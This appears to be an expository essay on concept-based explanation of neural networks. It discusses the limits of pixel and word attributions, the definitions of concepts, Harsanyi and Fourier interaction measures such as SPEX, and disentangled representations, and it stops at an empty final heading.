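# Concepts and underlying factors as the units of explanation for neural networks

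## Why explain a network in concepts instead of raw inputs?

Concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's behaviour in terms of properties a person can recognise, such as stripes, a wheel or a polite tone. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples. Training adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the outputs are mostly right, and nobody writes down what the finished program should look for. People who want to know why a network called one photograph a police van and another a taxi therefore have to work it out afterwards. Many early methods scored each input, such as a pixel or a word, separately. Concept-based methods use concepts as the unit of explanation instead, and most of the difficulties of the subject come from that change.

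### What a network takes in and what it computes

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of brightness values, and a language model receives a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each element of the input, whether a pixel, a patch of an image or a word, is a raw variable. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) write the network as a function $f$ that turns an input $x$, made of $d$ raw variables, into $K$ scores, one for each class. The score for class $k$, say "police van", is $f_k(x)$.

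A neural network computes in a series of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the previous layer and produces a new list, often thousands of entries long, called the layer's activation for that input. Each entry is the output of one neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for concepts along directions instead. A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations, and it can combine many neurons. An activation's strength along a direction is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For an activation of (3, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), the strength is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If the direction represents "red", redder pictures should give larger numbers.

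*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) writes a network's whole activation as a sum of directions, one for each concept, each multiplied by the strength of its concept in the input. For a headline about Novak Djokovic overwhelming Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon, the strengths for tennis, each player, England and a decisive victory would be above zero, and nearly all the others would be zero. This assumption about networks does not always hold. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites as evidence for it that researchers can detect many concepts with simple linear classifiers and can change a network's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. The survey also lists representations that no single direction captures, and treats the assumption as a useful approximation in some settings.

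An attribution is a number that measures how much one unit contributed to a particular output. One way to calculate it for a pixel is to cover a patch of the picture with grey and record how far the score falls. Another is to compute the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when the pixel changes very slightly. A third method, borrowed from game theory, averages what the pixel adds to every possible subset of the other pixels. A saliency map colours each pixel by its attribution.

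Barez and colleagues note that different methods for attributing a prediction to a network's inputs can give substantially different results, and that some are insensitive to the network's own parameters. Better methods might fix these faults, but even an exact attribution to pixels would still explain the prediction in terms of pixels rather than concepts.

### Where pixels and words fail

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give the example of a red sports car that a network has labelled "positive". A saliency map highlights the pixels on the car, but it doesn't show whether the network relied on the color, on the object being a car, or on the car being sporty. A network that relies on "red" should also label a red fire engine positive, while one that relies on "car" should do the same for a grey hatchback. Both networks could produce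 the same map for the sports car, so the map can't be used to predict how either would label the next picture.

Been Kim and colleagues tested people on an easier version of the problem, in an experiment that Yeh and colleagues recount. Each picture showed an object, such as a cab or a cucumber, with a caption along the bottom. By varying the noise in the picture and the caption, the experimenters produced some networks that relied only on the caption and others that relied only on the object. They then asked 50 people to tell from saliency maps which kind of network they were looking at. Only 52% got it right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When people were given scores for the concepts themselves, they were almost always right.

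The caption and the cab occupy different pixels, so a good pixel map should have been enough to tell them apart, unlike in the sports car example. The experiment cannot show whether the fault lay in the maps themselves or in using pixels as the unit of explanation. It also somewhat favoured the concept scores, because the experimenters knew the two candidates in advance and supplied scores for only those. Still, people plainly tend to see what they expect in pixel maps. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) cites the same work for the finding that people given identical explanations of this kind confidently drew contradictory conclusions.

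Attributing a network's output to a single word can leave unclear what the network responded to. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, suppose that an attribution method credits the token "Socrates" in the syllogism "Socrates is human; all humans are mortal; therefore Socrates is mortal". The network might be responding to that particular word, the presence of a name, the subject of a premise, a logical variable that could as well be "Plato", the whole pattern of the argument, or merely a capital letter at the start of a sentence. These are quite different kinds of explanation, but a single score on the token doesn't distinguish between them. Several also depend on the surrounding words, so the method credits one word for an effect that many words produce together.

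Zhang and Wang are less critical of image patches. A patch showing a dog's ear could matter for its shape, colour or texture, or because it is an ear, but they argue that these readings are few and closely related, so patches can serve reasonably well. But "red" and "car" are also just two readings of one patch of the sports car, and they lead to opposite predictions about the fire engine. Zhang and Wang conclude from their examples that distinct concepts must correspond to distinct units. Pixels meet this requirement only roughly, and tokens and polysemantic neurons do not meet it.

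An explanation in raw variables can be perfectly faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the network computes, and still be of little use. The extreme case is the full list of arithmetic operations the network performs. As Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) point out in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, researchers already have that list, but nobody regards having it as understanding the network.

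Anyone explaining a network has to choose the unit of explanation. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) called these units "cognitive chunks" and asked whether they should be raw variables, derived ones such as "chair" for a collection of pixels or "neurological disorder" for a collection of diseases, or whole typical examples. They expected the answer to vary with the reader, since a clinician groups diseases in ways that a layman does not.

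### Concepts, factors of variation and learned features

The literature often runs three things together under the words "concept" and "feature". A set of car photographs shows the difference.

A factor of variation is an underlying quantity whose changes produce differences among the pictures, such as the paint, the shape of the body, the lighting, or the camera angle. These factors belong to the world that produced the data and would exist even if no network or person had ever looked at the pictures.

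A concept is a property of inputs that a person can recognise, and usually name, across many examples. "Sporty" is a concept, but it doesn't correspond to any single factor because it depends on the height of a car's body, the wheels and perhaps the paint. Concepts also differ between people. Marconato and colleagues observe that "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but mean nothing to the patient.

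A learned feature is the output of an algorithm. For example, a sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct another network's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary. Each entry is a learned feature, with a direction and a strength on each input. It may match one concept or factor, mix several, or match nothing anyone can name.

Marconato and colleagues separate the levels mathematically. The factors cause the input, the network encodes the input into a representation, and the person has a separate vocabulary that may or may not match either. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) use this separation to narrow their task to recovering only the concepts someone cares about, rather than every factor that generated the data.

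"Feature" is the more ambiguous of the two words. Machine-learning writers have long used it for raw variables. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, find it used both for a part of the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers of mind call the internal part the vehicle of a representation and the thing represented its content. Evidence about what a network represents need not settle where the network represents it, or vice versa. Even when "feature" refers to a vehicle, its meaning varies. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that researchers have used the word for individual neurons, linear directions and the nodes of circuits (the sub-networks behind a particular behaviour), and that each use carries its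 own assumptions about what makes a unit interpretable.

### What counts as a concept

Ghorbani and colleagues admit that "a precise definition of a concept is not easy" and instead offer three requirements, which they don't claim are complete.

- **Meaningfulness.** An example of the concept means something on its own, and different people attach similar meanings to it. A single pixel may fail this, while a patch showing a wheel can pass.
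- **Coherency.** Examples of the concept look like each other and unlike examples of other concepts. Pictures of black and white stripes all have the stripes.
- **Importance.** The presence of the concept is necessary for correct predictions about the class.

One way to test whether people see the same concept in a group of images is to ask them to name it. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 participants to describe groups of image segments in one word, an average of 56% chose the most frequent word or a synonym of it. That is meaningful agreement given how many words they could have chosen, but a large minority saw something else, or the same thing at a different scale ("wheel" rather than "motorbike").

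Importance is a different sort of requirement because it depends on the network. In Ghorbani and colleagues' example, the object itself is necessary and the background colour is not. Yet in the network they studied, the most important concept for basketball pictures was the players' jerseys, which appeared in 48 of the 50 training pictures they inspected. A concept such as the jersey can therefore be important to the network even though it is irrelevant to what the network is supposed to recognise, and an explanation of the network must still report it.

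Other researchers do define concepts, but their definitions disagree. Yeh and colleagues loosely define a concept as a vector that stands for the activations of the relevant inputs, which places it inside one particular network. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines it as a function that takes an image and returns the probability that the concept is present. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) defines it as the set of possible outcomes of a random variable, such as gender or profession. Rajendran and colleagues define it as a linear map on a space of hidden variables. In their simplest case, a concept such as redness is given by a vector $a$, and an image with hidden variables $Z$ has redness of intensity $b$ when $\langle a, Z \rangle = b$. This product is calculated by the same multiplying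 and adding that gives the strength of a direction.

The number of concepts in an explanation depends on how a concept is defined, so a claim that an explanation uses only five concepts means little without the definition. "Profession" is one concept if a concept is a set of outcomes, but if a concept is a probability function, each profession needs its own. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations* treats "shiny blue feather" as one concept, while Rajendran and colleagues would build "small dark red objects" out of two, redness and size.

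The sharpest disagreement is over whether a concept must be one that people can understand. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, and say it need not have a natural human description. Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that machines and people each have concepts that the other lacks. Their example is the 37th move of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert players. The program may have recognised some general pattern on the board, but if so, nobody has yet identified it.

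Counting unnamed features as concepts conflicts with the requirement that concepts be meaningful to people. An inventory of what a network represents should include features that have no name, but a feature explains nothing to a reader who can't yet recognise it. That is a good reason to reserve "concept" for features people can recognise, and to call the rest directions or learned features until someone learns to recognise them.

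### Two senses of "atomic"

Researchers also want their units to be "atomic", and they mean two different things by it.

In one sense, a unit is indivisible if it does not divide into smaller parts in the network's representation. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses this sense, and so do Peng and colleagues, who explain the appeal of such units with an example about vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". The word is concise until they have to describe a tree standing alone, which becomes a "nosidewalk sidewalktree". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would work better.

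Whether a unit is atomic can also depend on the explanation and its reader. For Zhang and Wang, an atomic explanatory unit receives its attribution directly and is not broken down further in the chosen explanatory interface. It is one item because the reader treats it as one. Psychologists use the term "chunk" for a group of elements that a person holds in mind as a single item. How many chunks a reader can manage is a separate matter from what the network contains.

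A unit can be atomic to a reader but divisible in the network's representation. Leask and colleagues broke down the direction of a learned feature for "Einstein" into parts that they could label "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". An explanation can still use Einstein as a single unit, because a reader thinks of him as one man.

The days of the week show the reverse. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a unit irreducible if it does not split into lower-dimensional parts that are independent of each other or never occur together. They searched two language models and found irreducible units that arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, so one direction is not enough to represent the unit. Readers have seven separate words for places on the circle and probably aren't used to thinking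 of it as one thing. Rajendran and colleagues, who define an "atom" as a concept of exactly one dimension, would have to count the circle as two atoms.

A network may not have a single correct set of indivisible parts. Williams and colleagues compare this to biology, where a neuron's firing is a simple event at one level of description and the opening and closing of ion channels at the next level down. They argue that the best decomposition depends on the researcher's goal. Someone who only wants to know why a language model mentioned relativity can treat "Einstein" as a single unit. But an engineer who wants to remove Einstein from the model needs to know what makes up the Einstein direction, because removing it may also damage what the model represents about Germany.

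## How can one concept stand for an interaction among many raw variables?

Some words change what a network does only when they appear with certain other words. For example, "not" may have little effect on a review's sentiment by itself, but it reverses the effect of "good". An interaction is a joint effect of several variables that differs from the sum of their separate effects. Scores for single words leave out interactions. An explanation can list the interactions alongside the words, or it can replace the interacting words with one new unit, such as the concept "negated praise". We need to measure the interaction before we can see what this replacement gains and loses.

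### Measuring what variables do together

Covering a patch of a picture with grey is one example of masking. Most networks can't accept an input with a missing variable, so researchers replace the variable they want to remove with a fixed baseline value. This value should carry as little information as possible. In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace an image patch with the average colour of the pixels across all the images, and a word with a special placeholder token.

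Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, define interactions by masking. Let $N$ be the set of the $n$ variables in an input $x$. For any subset $T$, let $x_T$ be the input in which the variables in $T$ keep their values and all the others take their baseline values. The network's output on it, $v(x_T)$, is a single number, usually the logarithm of the odds that the network gives to the correct answer. Then $u(T) = v(x_T) - v(x_\emptyset)$ measures how far the variables in $T$ move the output away from its value on a fully masked input. The interaction among the variables in a set $S$ is

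$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, u(T),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of variables in $S$. The economist John Harsanyi introduced this quantity in 1963 for bargaining games, where it measures what a coalition of players gains beyond the gains of the smaller coalitions inside it. Machine-learning researchers call it the Harsanyi interaction.

For one variable, $I$ equals $u$. For two variables $a$ and $b$, it is $u(a,b) - u(a) - u(b)$, the joint effect minus the separate ones. For three variables, the formula subtracts the joint effect of each pair and then adds back the three single effects, because each single effect is included in two of the pairs.

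A Harsanyi interaction works like a logical AND. It contributes to the output only when every variable in its set is present, so masking any one of them removes the contribution. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "It is raining cats and dogs". The last four words together push a network towards the meaning "heavy rain", and masking "cats" removes this effect.

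### "Not good", word by word

Suppose that a sentiment classifier gives positive scores to favourable reviews, and that it produces the following (invented) results on the phrase "not good".

| Words left unmasked | $u$ |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "not" | −0.2 |
| "good" | 2 |
| "not" and "good" | −1.5 |

The interaction is −1.5 − (−0.2) − 2 = −3.3. Separately, the two words add up to +1.8, and the interaction lowers the total to −1.5.

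The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a game among its players. Used as an attribution, it is the average of what a variable adds to the score over every order of unmasking. Here there are only two orders. "Not" adds −0.2 if it comes first and −3.5 if it comes after "good", which averages to −1.85. "Good" adds 2 if it comes first and −1.3 if it comes after "not", which averages to +0.35. The two values sum to −1.5, which is the whole score.

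Ren and colleagues give an equivalent formula that shows where the interaction goes:

$$\phi(i) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{I(T)}{|T|},$$

where the sum runs over every set $T$ that contains the variable $i$. Each variable receives an equal share of every interaction it belongs to. "Good" gets its own 2 plus half of −3.3, which is 0.35.

In this review "good" lowered the score, since masking it would raise the score from −1.5 to −0.2. Yet its attribution of +0.35 suggests that it made the review slightly more favourable. That value is an average of +2 and −1.3, and describes neither case. The attributions also can't show that there was any negation, because a network with no interaction, in which "not" always added −1.85 and "good" always added +0.35, would receive the same two Shapley values.

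The same kind of error occurs with real classifiers. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Attributions to single words assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", although neither word is positive on its own. The positive sentiment comes from the pair, and masking "never" changes the classifier's prediction from positive to negative.

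### Recoding the pair as one variable

A single variable, "negated praise", can replace "not" and "good". It is either present or absent, so there are two cases instead of four. Its attribution is −1.5, which has the right sign and requires no averaging. In a ten-word review, merging one pair cuts the number of masked versions from 1,024 to 512.

A concept shortens an explanation most when it covers many interactions. "Never impressive" and "hardly brilliant", for example, are both negated praise. Five negating words and twenty words of praise make 100 possible pairs, each with its own interaction, and the single concept of negated praise could stand for all of them. This works only if the network treats the pairs alike, which would need to be checked.

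One drawback of merging the words into a single unit is that its score, −1.5 for "negated praise", doesn't show how the network would score "good" alone. Keeping the two words and adding the concept as a third variable avoids this loss. The score is then the sum of −0.2 for "not", +2 for "good" and −3.3 for "negated praise". This sum is exact for every masked version and contains no interactions, but it is as long as the table it replaces.

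The other drawback is that the reader must already know what the new variable means. It is harder to tell whether a sentence contains negated praise than whether it contains the words "not" and "good". "Not only good but superb" contains both words and negates nothing, while "I expected it to be good" may imply negated praise without containing "not". A reader who has the concept can settle such cases easily, but anyone else needs a definition that describes how the words combine, and the new variable was meant to make that description unnecessary.

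Recoding can also remove any interaction at all. Given ten words, one could invent a new variable for each of the 1,013 sets of two or more words, and the network's output would then be a plain sum. An explanation without interactions is therefore no achievement in itself. It has to use few new variables, and the reader has to understand them. (The new variables may also interact with each other, as when sarcasm reverses negated praise, which raises a separate problem for explanations in concepts.)

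### When a few interactions are enough

The Harsanyi interactions of an input reproduce the network's output on every masked version of it. For every subset $S$,

$$v(x_S) = v(x_\emptyset) + \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S} I(T).$$

Ren and colleagues call this universal matching. Substituting the definition of $I(T)$ into the sum proves it, because the positive and negative copies of $u(L)$ cancel for every $L$ smaller than $S$, leaving only $u(S)$. The theorem holds for any function of the masked inputs, even one that assigns each a random number, because it only rewrites $2^n$ outputs as one constant and $2^n - 1$ interactions. The interactions explain a network only if nearly all of them are also close to zero.

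Ren and colleagues prove that only a few interactions matter if a network meets three conditions. The symbol $\bar{u}^{(m)}$ denotes the average of $u$ over all sets of $m$ variables.

1. No interaction involves more than $M$ variables, for some $M$ smaller than $n$. An AND among 100 variables would vanish as soon as anyone masked one of them, and Ren and colleagues regard such a delicate pattern as overfitting that networks do not commonly learn.
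2. The average output does not fall as the number of unmasked variables grows, so $\bar{u}^{(m')} \le \bar{u}^{(m)}$ whenever $m' \le m$. Particular variables may still lower it.
3. The average output does not collapse under masking. For some positive constant $p$, $\bar{u}^{(m')} \ge (m'/m)^p\, \bar{u}^{(m)}$ whenever $m' \le m$. If $p = 1$, for example, half of the variables must preserve at least half of the average output.

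The argument has two steps. The conditions limit how fast the average output can change as variables appear, and this limits the sum of all the interactions of each size $k$. To get from a sum to a count, Ren and colleagues divide by the smallest strength $\tau$ that they treat as salient, and by $|\eta^{(k)}|$, the fraction of the total strength that remains after positive and negative interactions cancel. The number of salient interactions of size $k$ is then at most of the order of

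$$\frac{n^{p+\delta}}{\tau\,|\eta^{(k)}|},$$

where $\delta$ is a correction that they also bound. When $p$ is small, this grows far more slowly than the number of possible sets. The weak point is cancellation. If large positive and large negative interactions nearly balance, $|\eta^{(k)}|$ is tiny and the bound permits a great many of them.

Ren and colleagues trace the small number of interactions to the task. A network that must give sensible answers when part of its input is hidden can't depend on complex combinations of all the input variables. Their proof doesn't refer to the network's architecture or the sparsity of its parameters.

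### Counting interactions in trained networks

To check the theory, Ren and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset and had three language models predict the next word. In each sentence they chose ten meaningful words as the variables and left the others alone. Ten words can form 1,024 possible sets. They counted an interaction as salient if it was at least 5% as strong as the strongest one.

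| Model | Salient interactions (average) | Upper bound from the theorem (average) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 29 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 30 | 184 |

Of the possible interactions, 3 to 5% were salient, while the theorem guaranteed only that no more than about 18 to 29% would be. The constant $p$ was around 0.9 to 1.5, which is small enough for the bound to be useful. The average output rose with the number of unmasked words in 85 to 90% of the sentences. The proof doesn't apply to the remaining sentences, but the models still had only 43 to 80 salient interactions on average there, so something besides the three conditions must also keep the number low.

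The experimental procedure somewhat favoured finding few interactions. Ren and colleagues discarded sentences on which the model had low confidence or predicted a word like "the". Before counting, they also adjusted each output to remove noise, by up to 4% of the difference in output between the full and the fully masked input, and chose the adjustments that made the interactions sparsest. This is a reasonable way to treat noise, but it means that the counts describe slightly adjusted outputs.

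The same pattern of a few strong interactions and many near zero appeared in networks for images, tabular data and three-dimensional shapes. For the shapes, the variables were parts that people had labelled. In a network that recognises motorbikes, the light and front wheel together usually raised the score, while the front wheel, middle frame and back frame together usually lowered it. These results are easy to understand largely because "light" and "front wheel" were already concepts. Interactions among raw points would have had no such names, and with 2,500 points per shape, nobody could have computed them all.

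Two papers from 2026 apply the approach to newer language models. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether different models use the same interactions. They gave pairs of open models the same prompt, chose a next word to which both models assigned a high probability, and extracted each model's interactions among ten words of the prompt. They typically found 50 to 150 interactions per prompt. They counted an interaction as shared if it appeared in both models with the same sign.

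The two models shared few interactions, on average 2 to 22 depending on the model, while 58 to 78 appeared in only one of the two. But the shared interactions were stronger and mostly pushed in the same direction, while the others largely cancelled out. In more advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, shared interactions accounted for 61 to 77% of the prediction score by Lou and colleagues' measure. Older models such as BERT-large had less in common.

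Lou and colleagues suggest that advanced models may be converging on a common set of patterns. Two features of the measurement make this less certain. They computed the percentage on the whole prompt, where the unshared interactions cancel, but different interactions are active on a partly masked prompt, and the unshared ones may not cancel there. Shared interactions also tended to involve few words. Ten words form only 45 pairs but 252 sets of five, so two models are more likely to match on a pair by chance than on a set of five. The study covered models with up to about 15 billion parameters and no closed frontier models.

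In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tracked interactions through supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on examples of the desired output. Most of the change came within about the first 1,000 steps, when the models lost many interactions, mainly ones that involved many words, cancelled each other and did not appear in a second model. After that, training mostly added new interactions of the same kind, while the gap between performance on training and test data widened. The few interactions that survived throughout were simple, and on their own they predicted the target words in test data better than the discarded ones did.

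The strong, simple interactions persist through training and account for most of the prediction, which is some evidence that they are more than an artefact of the arithmetic. The count can also be used to decide when to stop fine-tuning. Neither this evidence nor this use depends on knowing what an interaction means.

### Searching longer inputs

Computing Harsanyi interactions exactly requires the network's output for every masked version of the input, and each additional variable doubles the number of versions, so these studies stop at around ten words. Other methods list every interaction up to a chosen size. Kang and colleagues report that those methods reach only about 20 variables, and built SPEX to handle about 1,000.

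SPEX describes the network's output in a different form, the Fourier form. With $f(S)$ for the output when the variables in $S$ are unmasked,

$$f(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T).$$

Each set $T$ has one coefficient $F(T)$, which is added when an even number of the variables in $T$ are unmasked and subtracted when the number is odd. For "not good", the coefficients are 0.075 for the empty set, 0.925 for "not", −0.175 for "good" and −0.825 for the pair. With both words unmasked, only the single-word coefficients change sign, so the sum is 0.075 − 0.925 + 0.175 − 0.825 = −1.5, the expected value. The Harsanyi interaction of the pair is −3.3, four times its Fourier coefficient.

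SPEX estimates Fourier coefficients first because they are less sensitive to noise than Harsanyi interactions. A Harsanyi interaction among the variables in $S$ adds and subtracts $2^{|S|}$ outputs, so small random errors accumulate. Ren and colleagues note that this multiplies the variance of the noise by $2^{|S|}$, which is 32 for an interaction of five words. A Fourier coefficient is an average over all the masked inputs, so small errors in the outputs stay small. SPEX can then convert the Fourier coefficients into Harsanyi interactions.

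SPEX avoids trying every set by assuming that only a few coefficients are large. It takes its masks from an error-correcting code, a method for recovering a message from a noisy transmission. Each large coefficient changes sign in a characteristic pattern from one mask to the next, and SPEX decodes this pattern to identify the variables in that coefficient's set.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX by using it to predict the network's output on randomly masked inputs. On long inputs, its predictions were up to 20% better than those from attributions to single variables. They also used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, in which people have marked the sentences needed for each answer. SPEX matched the marked sentences better than the rival interaction methods. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was between exactly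 the three marked sentences.

The drawback is that finding interactions of up to five variables in an input of 100 takes about 20,000 runs of the model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced this number by looking for further structure. They ran SPEX on 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task and examined the sets of variables with the largest coefficients. They removed one variable at a time from each set and measured what fraction of the resulting smaller sets were also among those with the largest coefficients. The average was consistently above 80%, so when a set of variables has a large interaction, the sets formed by removing one variable usually do too.

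ProxySPEX exploits this with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each one corrects the errors of those before it. A decision tree splits on one variable and then another, so it easily learns interactions that build up from smaller ones. ProxySPEX masks the input at random a few thousand times, trains the trees to predict the model's outputs, and computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees. It matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the model calls. Even for film reviews of 256 to 512 words, keeping only about 200 coefficients, fewer than one per word, gave the same accuracy as keeping them all.

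The finding about smaller sets is less informative about language than it may seem. A pure AND of five words, in which no smaller group has any effect, is a single interaction in Harsanyi form. In Fourier form, it has a coefficient of equal size for every subset of the five words, so it would score 100% on Butler and colleagues' measure. A high score is therefore possible even if "not" and "good" matter only together. It still shows that trees are a good way to search, which is all that ProxySPEX needs. Butler and colleagues' simulations confirm that the trees do poorly when a function has large interactions without the smaller ones.

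### Are few interactions the same as concepts?

Ren and colleagues describe their interactions as symbolic concepts, but they "ignore cognitive issues" and ask only whether a small set of patterns can reproduce the network's outputs. Chen and colleagues likewise say that nobody can define a human concept mathematically. This work is therefore evidence that the network's behaviour has a short description. Inferring that the patterns in that description are concepts is a further step, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

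Whether a description is short depends on the terms used to write it. An image network might recognise the sky by checking whether any patch is blue, which is an OR over the patches. An OR of two variables $a$ and $b$ equals $a + b - ab$, which is three AND terms, and an OR of $n$ variables takes $2^n - 1$. Parity, which is whether a number of items is odd or even, also takes $2^n - 1$ AND terms, but only one Fourier term. The following table counts the terms for ten variables, excluding the constant, using conversion formulas that Butler and colleagues list.

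| Function of ten variables | AND terms | OR terms | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten are present | 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| At least one is present | 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |
| An odd number are present | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1 |

Each of the three functions is easy to state in English, but is as simple as possible in one form and as complicated as possible in the other two. A count of interactions, such as 50, therefore depends on both the network and the chosen form, and a concept that people find simple can be impossible to see in the wrong form.

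Ren and colleagues discuss these cases themselves. They trained a small network to tell whether the number of ones in a ten-digit sequence was odd or even, and it classified all 1,000 training sequences correctly. The constant $p$ was between 9.9 and 19.7, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. They reply that they aimed to identify conditions under which interactions are sparse, and never claimed that every network meets them. Parity is also unlike ordinary classification, where hiding part of the input rarely changes the result completely. This is a sound defence of the theorem, and the much lower values of $p$ in language models support it.

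Their reply about the sky is less satisfactory. They say one can treat sky detection as a single concept, remove its effect from the output, and expect the rest to have sparse interactions. Like recoding "not good" as "negated praise", this requires someone to recognise the concept before counting the interactions, but the interactions were supposed to supply the concepts.

A more systematic answer is to allow AND and OR terms together. This method splits the output into two parts, $v = v_{\text{and}} + v_{\text{or}}$, describes the first with AND interactions and the second with OR interactions, and searches for the split that minimizes the total strength of the interactions. An OR interaction contributes whenever at least one of its variables is present, as when either "boring" or "disappointing" is enough to make a review negative. Chen and colleagues give a function of five variables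 that takes six terms with AND alone and four with both. The combined form handles the sky example well, but it doesn't obviously help with parity, which needs many terms of either kind.

Chen and colleagues point out that the combined form has its own problem. The matching theorem holds for every possible split, so an exact match can't show which split is right. They ran the search twice on the language model BERT, using the same sentence but different starting points. The two sets of strongest interactions both reproduced the network's outputs but overlapped by only 21%, so they gave mostly different explanations.

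Chen and colleagues' remedy is to extract interactions from several networks at once and prefer those that the networks share, which they regard as more faithful. This makes the results more stable, but agreement between networks is not the same as faithfulness. If one network relies on a quirk that no other network has, a faithful explanation of that network must include it, and an engineer looking for faults would be especially interested in it.

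The interaction also depends on the choice of baseline. In the invented example, masking "not" left a blank. Suppose the baseline were the word "very" instead, and the classifier gave 3 to "very good" and 0.1 to "very" alone. The interaction between "not" and "good" would then be −1.5 − 3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = −4.2 instead of −3.3, although neither the network nor the sentence has changed. Chen and colleagues note that swapping the baseline and the actual value even turns an OR into an AND. For example, if either "boring" or "disappointing" is enough to make a review negative, both words have to be removed to prevent that.

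Researchers have no neutral baseline. An average colour is still a colour, and a sentence full of placeholders is unusual, so the network may respond to it in unusual ways. Ren and colleagues mention earlier work that used the sparsity of interactions to choose the best baseline. This is sensible if one already believes that the true description is sparse, but the resulting sparsity is then not evidence for that belief.

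Finally, an interaction is between particular variables in a particular input, whereas a concept recurs across inputs that may have no words in common. Ren and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which samples of the same category shared many salient interactions. But in those experiments, people had already matched the parts across samples by hand, for example by labelling the front wheels of different motorbikes.

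Readers still have to interpret the interactions that SPEX finds, as one of Kang and colleagues' cases shows. They gave GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, an altered version of the trolley problem, the puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley away from five people on the track. In their version the trolley was already heading away from the five, so there was no reason to pull the lever, yet the model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was responding to the familiar form of the puzzle.

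That reading is plausible, and more informative than a complaint about the word "trolley". But "the familiar trolley problem" is their concept, and SPEX identified only the four words. If the model really responded to that concept, a version with a tram and a switch should mislead it too. The interaction can't show whether it would, because it contains no information about words that were not in the prompt. With 50 to 150 interactions for a single prompt, a reader would have to make far more such guesses than anyone can hold in mind at once. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues both acknowledge that interactions are hard for people to understand.

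## Are the factors by which data vary the right units?

A factor of variation, such as lighting, applies to a whole data set, whereas an interaction belongs to a single input. If each factor had its own place in the network's representation, an explanation could use the factors as its units. This requires that a learning method find the factors, usually without anyone listing them, and that a person be able to understand what it found.

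### Giving each factor its own component

Whitney (2016), in *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*, gives the example of a video of a room in which someone flips the light switch. Every pixel changes, but in a representation with one component for whether the lights are on, only that component changes. Whitney calls this representation more disentangled than the pixels.

Researchers often use an artificial data set called dSprites, in which each picture shows one white shape on a black background. A picture has 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels, but only five factors produced it: the shape, its size, its rotation, and its horizontal and vertical position. A disentangled representation would have a separate component for each factor.

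Most attempts to learn such representations used variational autoencoders, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013. An encoder network turns a picture $x$ into a short list of components $z$, often ten numbers, with some random noise added to each. A decoder network then tries to rebuild the picture from the list. Training minimizes

$$-\log p(x \mid z) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

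The first term is large when the decoder rebuilds the picture badly. The second measures how far the encoder's noisy output, $q(z \mid x)$, is from a fixed distribution $p(z)$ in which all the components are independent. The original method used $\beta = 1$. The β-VAE of 2017 used larger values, which limit how much information the components can carry. Later variants penalized statistical dependence between the components directly. Researchers hoped these penalties would make each component represent one factor.

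### A causal definition

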